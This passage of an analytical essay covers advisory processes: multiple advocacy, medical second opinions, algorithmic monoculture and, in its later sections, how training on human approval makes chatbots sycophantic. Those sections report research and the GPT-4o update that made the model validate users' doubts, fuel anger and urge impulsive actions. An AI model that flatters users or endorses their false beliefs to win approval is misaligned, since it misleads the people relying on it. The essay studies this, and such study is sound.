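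Destler also describes an option that no one was willing to advocate. He gave Richard Nixon's more centralised system much of the credit for the American decision to renounce biological weapons. Support for keeping them came mainly from one specialised branch of the Army, but neither the secretary of defence nor the secretary of state would accept the political consequences of recommending a change. Without a central review, the question had never reached the president.

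George (1972), in *Rejoinder to "Comment" by I. M. Destler*, answered with a longer list of cases. Besides Indochina and the missile crisis, he named the abandoned plan for a shared NATO nuclear force, the crises over islands off the Chinese coast in 1954–55 and 1958, and the Laos crisis of 1961. He wrote that multiple advocacy appeared to have helped restrain questionable choices in all six. He also complained that Destler had not addressed the drawbacks of Nixon's system, including its search for options without advocates and the conflicting roles it gave the national security assistant. The reply strengthens the claim that open disagreement can stop a bad policy, but it does not explain where a custodian gets his authority, and the only obvious source is the leader's backing.

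### Whether the procedure improved decisions

Moens (1988), in *The multiple advocacy strategy and the role of the custodian*, tested the scheme on the first two years of Jimmy Carter's presidency, which came close to following it. The four cases were a proposal for deep cuts in nuclear arms, the war in the Horn of Africa, the normalization of relations with China, and the fall of the Shah of Iran. Moens considered the basic principles sound but found that the procedure did not produce a range of options when the advisers already agreed. Moens's remedy was to appoint people with differing opinions. Unlike George, Moens thought the custodian could improve such a debate by joining it, as long as he did not make a habit of it.

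In a later book on the same cases, Moens traced how Zbigniew Brzezinski, Carter's national security adviser, turned from a broker into an advocate. Moens attributed the procedure's collapse specifically to the custodian's disregard for the free flow of information and open participation. A custodian can apparently have opinions without ruining the process, as long as he does not control what the leader hears.

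In *Harnessing Conflict in Foreign Policy Making* (2002), George and Eric Stern reviewed three decades of research and reported that practices associated with multiple advocacy had helped to uncover errors, but that leaders had used them too unevenly for a clear evaluation. George was assessing his own proposal, which is a reason to give the favourable finding less weight. Too much disagreement can also do harm. *The Polythink Syndrome and Elite Group Decision Making* describes groups whose members hold so many conflicting opinions that they quarrel and fail to decide.

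The evidence for multiple advocacy therefore supports the modest claim that advisers with different interests or information can expose errors that like-minded ones would miss. But a leader who does not want to hear them can easily undo the benefit. In February 1965, Vice-President Hubert Humphrey reportedly tried to stop the bombing of North Vietnam. According to Townsend Hoopes, a former under-secretary of the Air Force, the White House received his views coldly and excluded him from its inner councils for some months, until he decided to "get back on the team".

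## Medical second opinions

A patient can ask for a second opinion. *Outcomes of second opinions in general internal medicine* (Burger, Westerink and Vrijsen, 2020) defines this as a re-evaluation of a diagnosis or treatment by a second, independent doctor from the same medical field. The second doctor's independence depends largely on what he sees before he forms his view.

A patient seeking a second opinion often takes her file to a new doctor, who reads the first diagnosis before examining her. A laboratory can instead send a tissue sample to a second pathologist without the first report. In double reading, two specialists interpret the same scan or slide separately, as radiologists do with screening mammograms.

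A second doctor who knows the first diagnosis may make a better decision, since that diagnosis reflects an examination he did not carry out. But if knowing it makes him more likely to agree, the patient learns less from his agreement. Vashitz, Pliskin and colleagues (2012), in *Do First Opinions Affect Second Opinions?*, gave orthopaedic surgeons and neurologists eight hypothetical cases and told some of them what another physician had recommended. The earlier opinion swayed their judgement in some cases but not others, and more experienced doctors answered no differently from less experienced ones.

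In a later experiment, researchers at UCLA Health asked 149 pathologists to interpret skin biopsies from 90 patients. The biopsies ranged from benign to invasive melanoma (Advisory Board, 2022). More than a year later, the pathologists interpreted the same biopsies again, this time seeing a first diagnosis for a randomly selected subset of cases. Healthcare Purchasing News' *Potential dangers of first diagnoses* reports that this diagnosis was always either more or less severe than the pathologist's own earlier reading. The first diagnosis clearly influenced them, and the random selection rules out the possibility that they had only changed their minds about the harder cases.

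Doctors who give second opinions may also withhold some of their disagreement. *Patient-driven second opinions in oncology* (Jahanzeb, 2026) describes interviews with 26 Dutch cancer and blood specialists, who avoided reporting minor discrepancies to protect their relationships with the referring physicians.

### A changed diagnosis and a better one

Most studies of second opinions count how often the second doctor disagreed with the first. That number can be high even when the second opinion doesn't help the patient. If two doctors disagree about whether a patient needs an operation, one of them is wrong, and it may be the second.

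| Outcomes in 100 cases | Both right | Only the first right | Only the second right | Both wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each right 80% of the time, independent | 64 | 16 | 16 | 4 |
| First right 80%, second 90%, independent | 72 | 8 | 18 | 2 |
| Each right 80%, error correlation of 0.5 | 72 | 8 | 8 | 12 |

Two independent doctors of equal skill disagree in 32 cases out of 100. If patients always follow the second opinion, switching helps 16 of them and harms 16, so on average they gain nothing. If the second doctor is better, the two disagree in only 26 cases, and switching helps 18 patients and harms 8. Doctors whose errors are correlated disagree in only 16 cases, but when they agree they are right 86 per cent of the time, compared with 94 per cent for independent doctors of the same skill.

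*Extent of diagnostic agreement among medical referrals* (2017) compared the diagnoses of 286 patients referred to the Mayo Clinic, an American medical centre, with their final diagnoses there. The two were the same for 12 per cent of patients. For 66 per cent the final diagnosis was a more precise version of the original, and for 21 per cent it was distinctly different. The Mayo doctors were probably right more often than the referring clinicians, since they were specialists who could run further tests. But the study compared the diagnoses only with each other, so 21 per cent is a rate of disagreement, not of error. The patients were also not chosen at random. According to a Mayo Clinic news release, they included everyone whom nurse practitioners and physician assistants had referred over two years, along with an equal number of other patients.

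A much larger data set comes from an American programme that offers employees free second opinions. In 2011 and 2012, specialists completed 6,791 of them using patients' medical records. The second opinion confirmed the diagnosis in 56.8 per cent of cases, clarified it in 17 per cent and changed it in 14.8 per cent (Greenfield, Shmueli and colleagues, *Patient-initiated second medical consultations*, 2021). Advice about treatment changed more often, in 37.4 per cent of cases. Jahanzeb reports lower rates of change among the programme's patients with cancer or blood disorders, at 5.1 per cent for diagnosis and 27 per cent for treatment. Physicians estimated how much difference each opinion would make, but the study did not establish whether patients who received a different answer ended up healthier.

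An earlier review, *Patient-Initiated Second Opinions* (Payne, Singh and colleagues, 2014), screened 1,342 abstracts and found only seven articles that reported how often the two opinions agreed. The second typically confirmed the first, but between 10 and 62 per cent of second opinions led to a major change in diagnosis, treatment or prognosis. Here too, it was generally unknown whether the second opinion was accurate. Hardeep Singh, who worked on both this review and the study of the employee programme, asked which diagnosis was the real one: "The first one or the second one? Or maybe both are wrong" (quoted in the Maryland Foundation for Psychiatry's *Second Opinions Helpful, But Value In Outcomes Not Yet Proven*).

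Seven years later, Greenfield and colleagues reviewed 33 studies, none of which included a control group of patients. They write that disagreements had a potential major impact on patients in up to 58 per cent of cases, but this figure refers to 53 of the 91 discrepancies in a study of lung cancer. Those 53 amount to 28 per cent of all 188 patients in that study, which is the figure Jahanzeb gives. Jahanzeb, who reviewed 60 publications on cancer, cites changes in as many as 69 per cent of cases and acknowledges that the review was not systematic.

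The rate of disagreement also varies widely within a single specialty. In *Second opinion for degenerative spinal conditions*, a physiatrist (a specialist in physical rehabilitation) and an orthopaedic surgeon re-examined 485 patients and agreed with the original diagnosis in 53 per cent of cases. *Second opinions for spinal surgery* reports that they thought surgery necessary for only 143 of 425 patients who had been advised to have it. Another study in the same review, however, found 96 per cent agreement on diagnosis. Some studies assume which opinion was right. *The value of a specialized second-opinion pathological diagnosis*, which covers diseases of the mouth and jaw, treats the second diagnosis as definitive in all 59 cases of major disagreement.

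Burger and colleagues followed 173 patients who went to a hospital in Utrecht for a second opinion, 147 of whom had arrived without any diagnosis. The hospital made a new diagnosis for 23 patients, or 13 per cent. It replaced the existing diagnosis for only two of the 26 patients who already had one. The main complaint improved or disappeared in 52 per cent of patients with a new diagnosis and 25 per cent of the others. Some patients would have improved anyway, but the study had no comparison group to show how many.

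In *Clinical value of second opinions in oncology*, reviewers assessed 120 cancer cases. In 13, the second opinion changed the diagnosis in a way the reviewers expected to affect the patient's illness or prognosis. The reviewers agreed almost perfectly, but their judgments were predictions. Jahanzeb summarizes the study as if these effects had been observed, writing that the changes in treatment improved patients' prognoses or symptoms.

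Breast imaging provides firmer evidence, because further tests can show whether a cancer is there. *Repeat Breast Ultrasound Demonstrates Utility with Added Cancer Detection* cites work by Whorms and colleagues, in which specialists re-read images from other hospitals. They disagreed with the original reading in 16 per cent of cases, changed the patient's management in 7 per cent and found additional cancers in 4 per cent. The count favours the second readers, though, because a cancer they wrongly dismissed might not come to light for years.

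### Pooling independent diagnoses

Researchers can avoid much of this uncertainty by collecting many doctors' readings of cases with a known or agreed answer and combining the readings by computer. The doctors never confer, so they cannot influence one another.

*Evaluation of 12 strategies for obtaining second opinions* (Elmore, Tosteson and colleagues, 2016) tested whether second opinions reduce diagnostic errors, using readings of 240 breast biopsies by 115 pathologists. Misclassification fell from 24.7 to 18 per cent when every biopsy received a second opinion, according to a summary by Cutler and Kolter. The second opinion helped regardless of how confident the pathologists were, so a patient has little reason to skip one merely because her first doctor sounds sure.

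The size of the improvement also roughly indicates how correlated the pathologists' errors were. Suppose a third reader settles any disagreement, as in *Assessment of Second-Opinion Strategies for Diagnoses of Cutaneous Melanocytic Lesions*, a similar study of skin biopsies. If each reader is wrong 24.7 per cent of the time and their errors are independent, the combined diagnosis should be wrong at most about 15 per cent of the time. A result of 18 per cent suggests that some slides mislead many pathologists at once.

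In *Collective Intelligence Meets Medical Decision-Making*, Wolf, Krause and colleagues (2015) combined radiologists' independent readings of mammograms. Compared with single radiologists, majority and quorum rules recalled more of the women who had cancer and fewer of those who did not. The researchers claimed in their subtitle that the group outperformed the best radiologist, but a year later some of them found that this depends on who is in the group.

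In *Boosting medical diagnostics by pooling independent judgments*, Kurvers, Herzog and colleagues (2016) used more than 20,000 diagnoses of breast and skin cancer by more than 140 doctors. They tested groups that adopted either the majority's diagnosis or that of the most confident doctor. A group did better than its best doctor only if its members were similarly accurate, as the Max Planck Society's *Diagnoses* explains. If their accuracy differed too much, the best doctor alone did better. This held for groups of different sizes and for best doctors of different ability.

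If two doctors who are each right 70 per cent of the time join a colleague who is right 80 per cent of the time, and the three make errors independently, their majority is right 82.6 per cent of the time, which is better than the colleague alone. If the colleague is right 90 per cent of the time, the majority is right only 86.8 per cent of the time, because the two weaker doctors sometimes outvote her when she is right. The majority is more accurate than the colleague only if she is right less than about 84 per cent of the time.

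A patient can use this result only if she knows which doctor is best, and she usually doesn't. *Combining independent decisions increases diagnostic accuracy of reading lumbosacral radiographs* found the same pattern in images of the lower spine. It concluded that when there is no information about individual readers, combining their decisions is preferable because the group still beats its average member.

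Diagnosis is harder to pool when the doctor must choose among hundreds of diseases. Barnett, Boddupalli and colleagues (2019), in *Comparative Accuracy of Diagnosis by Collective Intelligence of Multiple Physicians*, merged doctors' ranked lists of possible diagnoses for cases on an online platform. Groups of two were more accurate than individuals, and accuracy rose further in groups of up to nine. Groups of non-specialists also beat individual specialists on cases in the specialists' own fields. But *Automating hybrid collective intelligence in open-ended medical diagnostics* objects that human experts had to decide whether each answer matched the correct one, so the scores are open to dispute. The cases were also written up in advance, so the doctors did not have to work out what to ask or which tests to order.

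### Who asks, and what doctors share

Patients who seek second opinions are not typical. Greenfield and colleagues found that they tend to be middle-aged, better educated and better off, and are more often women than men. Many have conditions that their first doctor could not explain, which probably makes disagreement more likely. In Japan, only 1.6 per cent of more than 2.6 million cancer patients sought a second opinion, according to Jahanzeb. How often second opinions differ from the first among such patients is therefore a poor guide to how often they would differ among others. When prostate biopsies went to a second pathologist, the diagnosis changed in 41.4 per cent of cases if the urologist had requested the review and in 25 per cent if the patient had.

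Many patients also hope for a particular answer. Greenfield and colleagues report that 59 per cent of patients seeking a second opinion at one neurological clinic wanted a different diagnosis or treatment. In a group of eye patients, 41 per cent had come because their first doctor said that nothing could be done or that the outlook was poor. A patient who keeps looking until a doctor gives her better news is choosing the advice that matches her hopes. High satisfaction with second opinions is therefore weak evidence that the advice was good, even in Israel, where 91 per cent of people who had obtained one preferred it to the first.

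Second doctors often rely on the same textbooks and guidelines as the first. *Improving the Quality of Care for Cancer Patients through Oncological Second Opinions* had a board of specialists align its recommendations with German national guidelines, and recorded whether the first doctor's advice had also complied. This is a reasonable way to catch a doctor who is out of date, but it can't detect a mistake in the guidelines, because a doctor who repeats the mistake counts as compliant.

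Doctors in one specialty may also share a preference for its methods. Jahanzeb cites a survey of 238 men with prostate cancer and their urologists, who are surgeons by training. Recommendations for surgery rose from 71 per cent in first opinions to 91 per cent in second opinions, including for low-risk disease. Some of this increase may reflect which men sought a second opinion, but a man who wants to know whether he needs an operation would probably learn more from a radiotherapist than from another urologist.

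### When a second opinion is worth its cost

Greenfield and colleagues found no study of whether second opinions that patients seek for themselves are worth the money. Second opinions can also involve repeated tests and a wait for a diagnosis. In Utrecht, 89 per cent of the conventional blood tests repeated earlier ones, as did between 23 and 33 per cent of scans, endoscopies and tissue tests. Patients who received a diagnosis waited a median of 64 days for it.

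Halasy and Shafrin (2021), in *When Should You Trust Your Doctor?*, approach the question using expected utility, which weighs the value of each possible outcome by its probability. For example, suppose surgeons have recommended a back operation to 100 patients, of whom 80 need it. A second doctor who is right 80 per cent of the time, and whose errors are independent of the surgeons', will object to 16 of the 20 unnecessary operations and 16 of the 80 necessary ones. If every objection leads to a postponement, avoiding one unnecessary operation takes about six consultations and leaves one patient waiting for treatment she needs. That is worthwhile if surgery is risky and waiting does little harm, but not if the patient has a fast-growing tumour.

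Now suppose that half of the unnecessary operations result from a belief that the second doctor shares. He approves all ten of those and objects to only eight of the others, while still delaying 16 patients who need surgery. Avoiding one unnecessary operation now takes more than twelve consultations and delays surgery for two patients who need it. A second opinion is therefore most likely to be worthwhile when the decision is serious and hard to reverse, the patient can safely wait, and the second doctor has relevant expertise or training that the first lacked. The patient can further improve her chances of benefiting, at no extra expense, by asking the second doctor to write down his own view before he reads the first doctor's conclusion.

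## What changes when millions ask the same adviser

A patient who doubts her doctor can look for another who trained elsewhere. People who all consult the same chatbot give up that option. The chatbot's mistakes make their opinions more alike, but its flattery leaves them as divided as before, because it follows what each user already leans toward.

### The same answer or the same agreement

A toy model, meant only as an illustration, can show how the two effects trade off. Suppose people ask a chatbot how many loaves a new bakery will sell by nine in the morning, and each reveals her own guess. Let b be the chatbot's own error, u the error in the user's guess, and s the strength of agreement, from 0 to 1. Then

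error in the reply = (1 − s)b + su

The chatbot's agreement with the user, s, ranges from 0, where it gives its own estimate, to 1, where it repeats the user's guess. Suppose the chatbot's own estimate is 2 loaves too high and the accountant's is 10 too high. With strong agreement (s = 0.8), the reply she gets is 0.2 × 2 + 0.8 × 10, or 8.4, loaves too high. With weak agreement (s = 0.2), it is only 3.6 too high, but the chatbot's own contribution to the error, which every other user also receives, rises from 0.4 to 1.6.

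If people act separately on what they hear, the accountant's smaller total error matters more. The shared part of the error matters when a process such as an election or a market combines many people's judgements. Suppose a hundred people ask about the same bakery, and their guesses have independent errors with an average of zero and a standard deviation of 10.

| Loaves | s = 0.8 | s = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|
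| Error in the accountant's reply | 8.4 | 3.6 |
| Part of the error shared by all users | 0.4 | 1.6 |
| Spread of the replies (standard deviation) | 8 | 2 |
| Typical error of one user's reply | 8.0 | 2.6 |
| Typical error of the average of 100 replies | 0.9 | 1.6 |

The less flattering chatbot gives the typical user a much better answer but makes the average of the hundred replies worse. With 25 users, the two chatbots' average replies are equally accurate. Reducing flattery therefore helps each user but makes the chatbot's own errors matter more across the population, so fixing them becomes more valuable. Removing one loaf from the chatbot's own error takes 0.8 of a loaf off everyone's reply at s = 0.2, but only 0.2 at s = 0.8.

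This cost depends on users' errors cancelling out. People who want to open bakeries are probably optimists. If their guesses were 5 loaves too high on average, the shared error would be 4.4 at s = 0.8 and 2.6 at s = 0.2, so less flattery would be better for the population too. When the users' average error and the chatbot's error run in the same direction, reducing agreement raises the shared error only if the chatbot's is larger.

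A company can make its AI defer more to all its users within days. On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update that made GPT-4o, a model used in ChatGPT, noticeably more sycophantic. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes a model that validated doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions. Among several changes in training, OpenAI had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. The update moved the replies further towards whatever each user already thought or felt, rather than towards a common opinion. A president's advisers are unlikely to all become more deferential over the same two days, but no one could correct them all as quickly as OpenAI corrected its model. It began restoring the earlier version on 28 April and finished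 in about 24 hours.

### How a more accurate algorithm can lower total welfare

In the toy model, a shared error does harm only when someone pools the answers. *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* (Kleinberg and Raghavan, 2021) found that a shared algorithm can also do harm when people compete for the same things, even if it is more accurate than the judgement it replaces.

In their model, two firms each hire one person from the same pool of candidates. Each firm can rank the candidates with its own human evaluator or buy a ranking from a single vendor. The human evaluators are equally accurate and make independent errors. The vendor's algorithm is more accurate, but it gives both firms the same ranking. The firms hire in random order, each taking the highest candidate on its list still available, and every candidate accepts. Welfare is the total value of the two people hired.

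The result requires two further conditions. When two independent, equally accurate rankings disagree about who is best, the top candidate on each list must be better, on average, than the second. The firm that hires second must also do better, on average, if the first firm used a less accurate ranking, since that leaves better candidates to choose from.

Suppose the algorithm is only as accurate as a human evaluator, and one firm already uses it. By the first condition, the other firm does better with its own evaluator, because if it hires second, a fresh opinion is worth more than the next name on a list that has already been used. If the algorithm becomes more accurate, at some point this firm would earn the same with either. But by the second condition, it would earn more with its evaluator if its rival used an evaluator too. Both firms would therefore earn more if neither used the algorithm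 than if both did. This is still true if the algorithm is slightly more accurate than that, even though each firm then does better using it whatever the other does.

For example, suppose three candidates are worth 20,000, 10,000 and nothing, and each pair in the wrong order divides a ranking's probability by 2 for a human evaluator and by 2.15 for the algorithm. (This is the Mallows model, a standard model of ranking that Kleinberg and Raghavan use.) The algorithm puts the best candidate first 59.5 per cent of the time, compared with 57.1 per cent for a human, so both firms adopt it. But the best candidate then goes unhired 12.9 per cent of the time, up from 11.6 per cent when each firm used its own evaluator. When the algorithm puts her last, the second firm repeats the mistake, whereas an independent evaluator might have ranked her higher. The total value of the two hires falls, on average,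 from about 24,830 to 24,660.

That loss is under 1 per cent. In an example with a different kind of error, Kleinberg and Raghavan found a loss of about 4 per cent, and they also constructed cases in which the total falls from positive to negative. The loss disappears if the algorithm is much more accurate than the evaluators. It does not arise in the Plackett-Luce model, another standard model of ranking, where the second firm does equally well with a shared or an independent ranking of the same accuracy. *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026) gives a tight bound on the loss in a hiring market with advice and concludes that monoculture does not seem to pose a grave risk to welfare there.

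Most personal advice lacks the competition that produces this result. If a chatbot correctly tells one man to have a lump examined, it can give the next man the same advice without making the first worse off. The result applies more closely when people want something that only a few can have. A chatbot that recommends the same vacant shop to every would-be baker in a town will disappoint all but one of them, and if it has overlooked a better shop, none of them will bid for it.

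### Objections to monoculture, in hiring and in advice

Raghavan also co-wrote a detailed defence of monoculture with Hedden, *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics* (2026). They examine three kinds of objection, about exclusion, agency and information, mostly in hiring, and conclude that monoculture is less of a problem than its critics suppose. Some of their replies rely on features of hiring that advice doesn't have.

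#### Exclusion

The best-known objection is that a shared algorithm can shut the same person out everywhere, because firms using the same scores will reject the same applicant. Hedden and Raghavan reply that this overlooks the other applicants. If the first firm hires its favourite, the runner-up becomes the next firm's favourite. With a fixed number of jobs and applicants, the same number of people end up without work whether or not the firms share an algorithm. Even when firms use different algorithms, someone can miss out despite being ranked second by every firm, if each has a different first choice.

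Critics also worry that one biased algorithm could exclude a whole group. Hedden and Raghavan answer that the risk depends on which algorithms are available. If every one ranks some group last, a single algorithm is certain to exclude a group, while a mixture may not. A single algorithm excludes no group if none of those available is that biased, but a mixture still could by chance.

The reply about fixed numbers does not apply to advice, because good advice is not scarce. When a chatbot misleads one person, nobody else gets the correct answer in her place. Hedden and Raghavan accept that the reply does not apply to film awards either, because every jury can choose the same actor, so a shared ranking probably would exclude more people.

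A patient misled by one doctor can still get the right answer from another whose mistakes are independent of the first's. If all patients rely on the same chatbot and it misjudges a condition, asking again doesn't help anyone who has that condition. The exclusion objection is therefore stronger for advice than for hiring.

Hedden and Raghavan also point out that discrimination may be easier to find and correct when outcomes depend on one algorithm. The GPT-4o episode partly supports this. OpenAI recognised the problem within days and reversed it for everyone, but its pre-release tests had missed it.

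#### Agency

A rejected applicant can improve her application and try another firm, but this helps less if every firm uses the same scores. Hedden and Raghavan reply that a sensible algorithm would respond to changes an applicant can make, such as gaining new qualifications. They add that a varied system rewards people who can afford to send many applications. The opposite worry is that a single algorithm gives applicants one target to manipulate. They answer that applicants can also manipulate one firm's algorithm when firms use different ones, and that an average of several scores would be harder to manipulate.

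Most of this has little to do with advice, since the person asking isn't competing for a high score. The worry about manipulation does apply, though, because other people have reasons to influence what she hears. An oven company would like chatbots to recommend its ovens, and it is easier to tailor a website to one chatbot than to win over thousands of independent bakers.

#### Pooled information

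Hedden and Raghavan find objections about information more convincing. Many independent evaluators collectively know more than one equally good evaluator. Hedden and Raghavan discuss a model by Peng and Garg in which each firm makes its own noisy estimate of every candidate. As the number of firms grows, the probability that only the best candidates are hired approaches 1, provided that very large errors are rare enough. When such errors are common, firms can learn almost nothing about a candidate from her highest score, and hiring becomes random.

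Hedden and Raghavan give three replies. First, the errors of human evaluators and separate algorithms are not fully independent, so a varied system loses some of its advantage. Second, firms can choose to look for independent information if it benefits them. According to a result they report, when firms have this choice, the best possible total value is at most twice what the market achieves, and the gap is usually much smaller. Third, a single algorithm could combine the estimates of all the separate ones. In their simulations with 1,000 candidates, this combined algorithm did best, separate algorithms came close behind, and a single ordinary algorithm did worst.

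The point about correlated errors applies equally to advice, because friends and doctors share mistakes too. The argument from competition is weaker for advice. A firm that finds an overlooked candidate profits from her work, but people who take bad advice may never learn what a better adviser would have told them, so they have less reason to look for one.

Combining estimates works for advice only if someone still produces them independently. Hedden and Raghavan acknowledge a similar difficulty in hiring, where building the combined algorithm might mean asking every hiring manager for an opinion, which would defeat the purpose of automation.

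#### Exploration

Hedden and Raghavan consider the last objection perhaps the most compelling. A system that always recommends what has worked best so far may stop trying a better option after a few unlucky results.

Hedden and Raghavan model monoculture with people who arrive one after another and choose between two options with unknown success rates. Each person picks the option with the better record. Under monoculture, everyone sees the same record, while in the alternative, separate groups keep their own. In simulations with 1,000 people, society more often failed to identify the better option when everyone shared a record. They also prove that this holds in general if enough people take part.

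Suppose there are two exercises for back pain, and any group has a one-in-five chance of abandoning the better one after a run of bad luck. If the whole population relies on a single record of results, the chance that everyone abandons the better exercise is also one in five. If five groups keep separate records and their luck is independent, the chance that all five abandon it is about one in 3,000.

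Hedden and Raghavan reply that online platforms already experiment with what they show, and that a few people who ignore the recommendation or have unusual tastes can provide enough variety. In hiring, firms also have to try different people because they can't all hire the same person. Even so, in Hedden and Raghavan's simulation of hiring, separate algorithms explored better than a single ordinary one.

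This objection applies more strongly to advice than to hiring, because most advice has no such limit: a million people with back pain can all try the same exercise. Unlike in the model, though, chatbots do not routinely find out how their advice turned out, so the record consists mainly of what people write about their experiences. If everyone tries the same exercise, nobody writes about trying any other. A flattering chatbot would do less damage here, because it would encourage people with different hunches to try different things.

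### Evidence that writing and ideas become more alike

*The Homogenizing Effect of Large Language Models on Human Expression and Thought* (Sourati, Ziabari and Dehghani, 2025) reviews evidence that people who use the same models become more alike. Texts written by language models vary less in style and vocabulary than those written by people. College application essays by models resemble those of affluent applicants and differ less from one another. Variation in style has also declined on Reddit and in scientific writing. Sourati and colleagues attribute the loss of variety partly to training on next-word prediction, which favours common continuations, and partly to training on human preferences. The decline on Reddit may have other causes as well, so it is harder to interpret than the findings about models' own texts.

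People's work can become more alike even as each person's work improves. In an experiment published in 2024, Doshi and Hauser found that AI-generated ideas made individual stories more creative but also more similar to one another. A writer who saw only their own story would not notice the similarity. In the hiring model, too, each firm gains by using the algorithm, whatever the other firm does.

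In *Narrowing the Horizon*, Peter, Simperl and Devlin (2026) studied which ideas models mention. They asked models 64 versions of a question about the best or most promising solution to climate change, 50 times each, and sorted the solutions into 48 topics. They also compared models from eight families before and after post-training. Post-training changed which solutions were prominent, and models specialised in the subject could preserve a wider range. The questions revealed no leaning that the chatbots could agree with, so in terms of the toy model, the experiment observed only the shared answers.

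*Linguistic Monoculture in LLM-Assisted Language Use* (Thejaswi, Kulshreshta and Oettershagen, 2026) models writing style with nearly the same equation as the toy model. Each writer's style settles at (1 − λ)r + λq, where r is the style she prefers, q is the language model's style and λ is the pressure to conform. As λ approaches 1, all writers come to write like the language model. If the company keeps retraining it on their text and they all conform equally, the common style moves to a weighted average of what they prefer, but their styles end up no further apart than before. Language models personalised to each writer can preserve more variety. This is harmless for style, where there may be no correct answer, but a chatbot that preserves variety in factual beliefs by adapting to each person may simply leave each with her own mistake.

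Similar wording also does not prove similar thinking. Burtch (2026), in *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Monoculture*, separated the two by studying 61,565 programs that people had submitted to 285 contests on Kaggle, a website for machine-learning competitions, between 2019 and mid-2026. Many of the programs set a random seed, a number that makes their random choices repeatable. Almost any number will do, but programmers have long favoured 42, a joke from *The Hitchhiker's Guide to the Galaxy*. By May 2026, 91.9 per cent of submissions that set a seed used 42 at least once. The share had grown by about 0.3 percentage points a month before ChatGPT's release and by about 1.2 afterwards. (Burtch's text gives 0.92 for the later rate, but in the regression that is the amount added to the earlier one.)

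Burtch then compared submissions within each contest by their literal code and by a measure designed to capture what the code does. After ChatGPT's release, the literal code became more alike, but similarity on the second measure showed no significant change. The same was true among contestants who had taken part before the release, so an influx of beginners does not explain the pattern.

The result for approaches is less certain than it sounds. The margin of error for the average distance between submissions is wide enough to include a decline as steep as the one in literal code. A second measure, the number of independent ways in which submissions to a contest differ, is more convincing because its margin of error rules out a comparable decline. But on the distance measure, contests with more AI-written comments had somewhat more similar approaches, and this effect was about half as large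 as the one for literal code.

Burtch attributes the pattern to the choices people leave to the model. A contestant may tell it which machine-learning algorithm to use but not how to name variables or load the data. Variable names and data loading were among the things that converged, while the choice of algorithm did not. Kaggle contests also reward people for being different, so approaches might converge more in ordinary work. In contests with more similar submissions, scores fell further when Kaggle moved from the public leaderboard to the private one. This would happen if contestants had overlooked the same things, but the association doesn't show that similarity caused the larger drop.

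Contestants usually did not leave the main decision to the chatbot, but someone who asks for advice may. She is likely to get the same default answer as everyone else who asks, unless she reveals a leaning, which a sycophantic chatbot tends to endorse. Both can happen in one conversation. The accountant has made it clear that she wants to leave her job, so the chatbot endorses that. But she has said nothing about what to bake or when to open, so it may give her the same plan for those as every other new baker in town.

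## How training on approval produces flattery

The accountant's two chatbots may come from companies that share no data, and both may still flatter her. Each company asked people to rate answers, and people tend to prefer answers that agree with them. If that preference is common enough, every company will separately train it into its model.

### What raters prefer

In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023) used five assistants from Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta to test the hypothesis that human ratings teach flattery. All five commented more favourably on a text if the user claimed to like it. When a user tentatively suggested a wrong answer, accuracy fell by up to 27 per cent. Claude 1.3 wrongly admitted a mistake on 98 per cent of questions when users asked whether it was sure.

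To look for a cause of flattery, Sharma and colleagues took 15,000 pairs of answers from HH-RLHF, a public set of Anthropic's preference data. They had GPT-4 compare the answers in each pair on 23 features, such as which was more truthful and which better matched the user's beliefs. A statistical model predicted the rater's choice from these features. It was right 71.3 per cent of the time on new pairs, about as often as a large reward model trained on the same data. Matching the user's beliefs was consistently among the best predictors, but raters also favoured truthful answers, and no single feature changed an answer's chance of being preferred by more than about 6 percentage points.

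Sharma and colleagues also wrote answers to 266 misconceptions. The reward model used to train Claude 2 scored a persuasive flattering answer above a bare correction 95 per cent of the time. Corrections that explained the mistake usually scored higher than flattery, but on the hardest misconceptions flattery still scored higher 45 per cent of the time. Human raters also chose the explained correction less often as the misconceptions became harder. These raters had not expressed the mistaken beliefs and could not look anything up, so the flattering answers may simply have convinced them.

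Newer evidence suggests the preference is weaker and less uniform. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026) used a language model to grade how agreeable each answer was and whether the user's claim was valid. It compared three datasets: HH-RLHF, rated by paid workers; Chatbot Arena, where members of the public vote on answers; and Community Alignment, which has raters in five countries. The table gives the share of comparisons in which the preferred answer was more agreeable, minus the share in which it was less agreeable.

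| Gap in favour of agreeable answers, in percentage points | HH-RLHF | Chatbot Arena | Community Alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| All comparisons | +10.6 | +8.6 | +1.5 |
| Valid factual claims | +14.5 | +14.2 | +4.1 |
| Contested moral or interpersonal claims | +14.7 | +19.6 | +3.3 |
| Invalid moral or interpersonal claims | +3.4 | +23.4 | −2.3 |

Much of the preference for agreement concerns claims that deserve it. On invalid moral claims, where agreement does harm, the Arena's voters strongly favoured agreement and Community Alignment's raters slightly opposed it. Companies that recruit different raters or give them different instructions could therefore reward different things. But Bhattacharjee and colleagues point out that even a model trained on many cases of agreement with valid claims may learn a general link between agreement and reward, and then apply it to users who are wrong. They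 did not test this by training a model on the three datasets.

### How training enlarges a small preference

These gaps may look too small to matter. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, worked out when training enlarges them. (RLHF, or reinforcement learning from human feedback, is the usual name for training with a reward model.)

Let x be a message that states or implies a false belief, and y a possible answer. A(x, y) is 1 if the answer endorses the belief and 0 if it does not. A model's policy, π, is the probability it gives to each possible answer. The sycophancy of a policy is then

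S(π) = average of A(x, y)

taken over messages with false beliefs and over the answers the model gives to them.

In training, the company raises the model's average reward but subtracts a penalty for moving away from the base model, meaning the model as it was before this stage. A number β sets how hard the training pushes towards reward. The ideal result is a reward-tilted policy:

π_β(y|x) = π_base(y|x) × e^(βr(x, y)) / Z

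Here r is the reward, and Z is the base model's average of e^(βr), which makes the probabilities add up to 1. Training multiplies the probability of each answer by a factor that grows exponentially with its reward. The average agreement after training is therefore the base model's average of A × e^(βr), divided by Z. Subtracting the original average of A gives the main theorem:

change in agreement = Cov(A, e^(βr)) / Z

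The covariance is taken over the base model's answers. Z is always positive, so agreement with a given false belief rises exactly when it covaries positively with the exponentiated reward. For sycophancy to rise overall, the average of the right-hand side over all messages must be positive.

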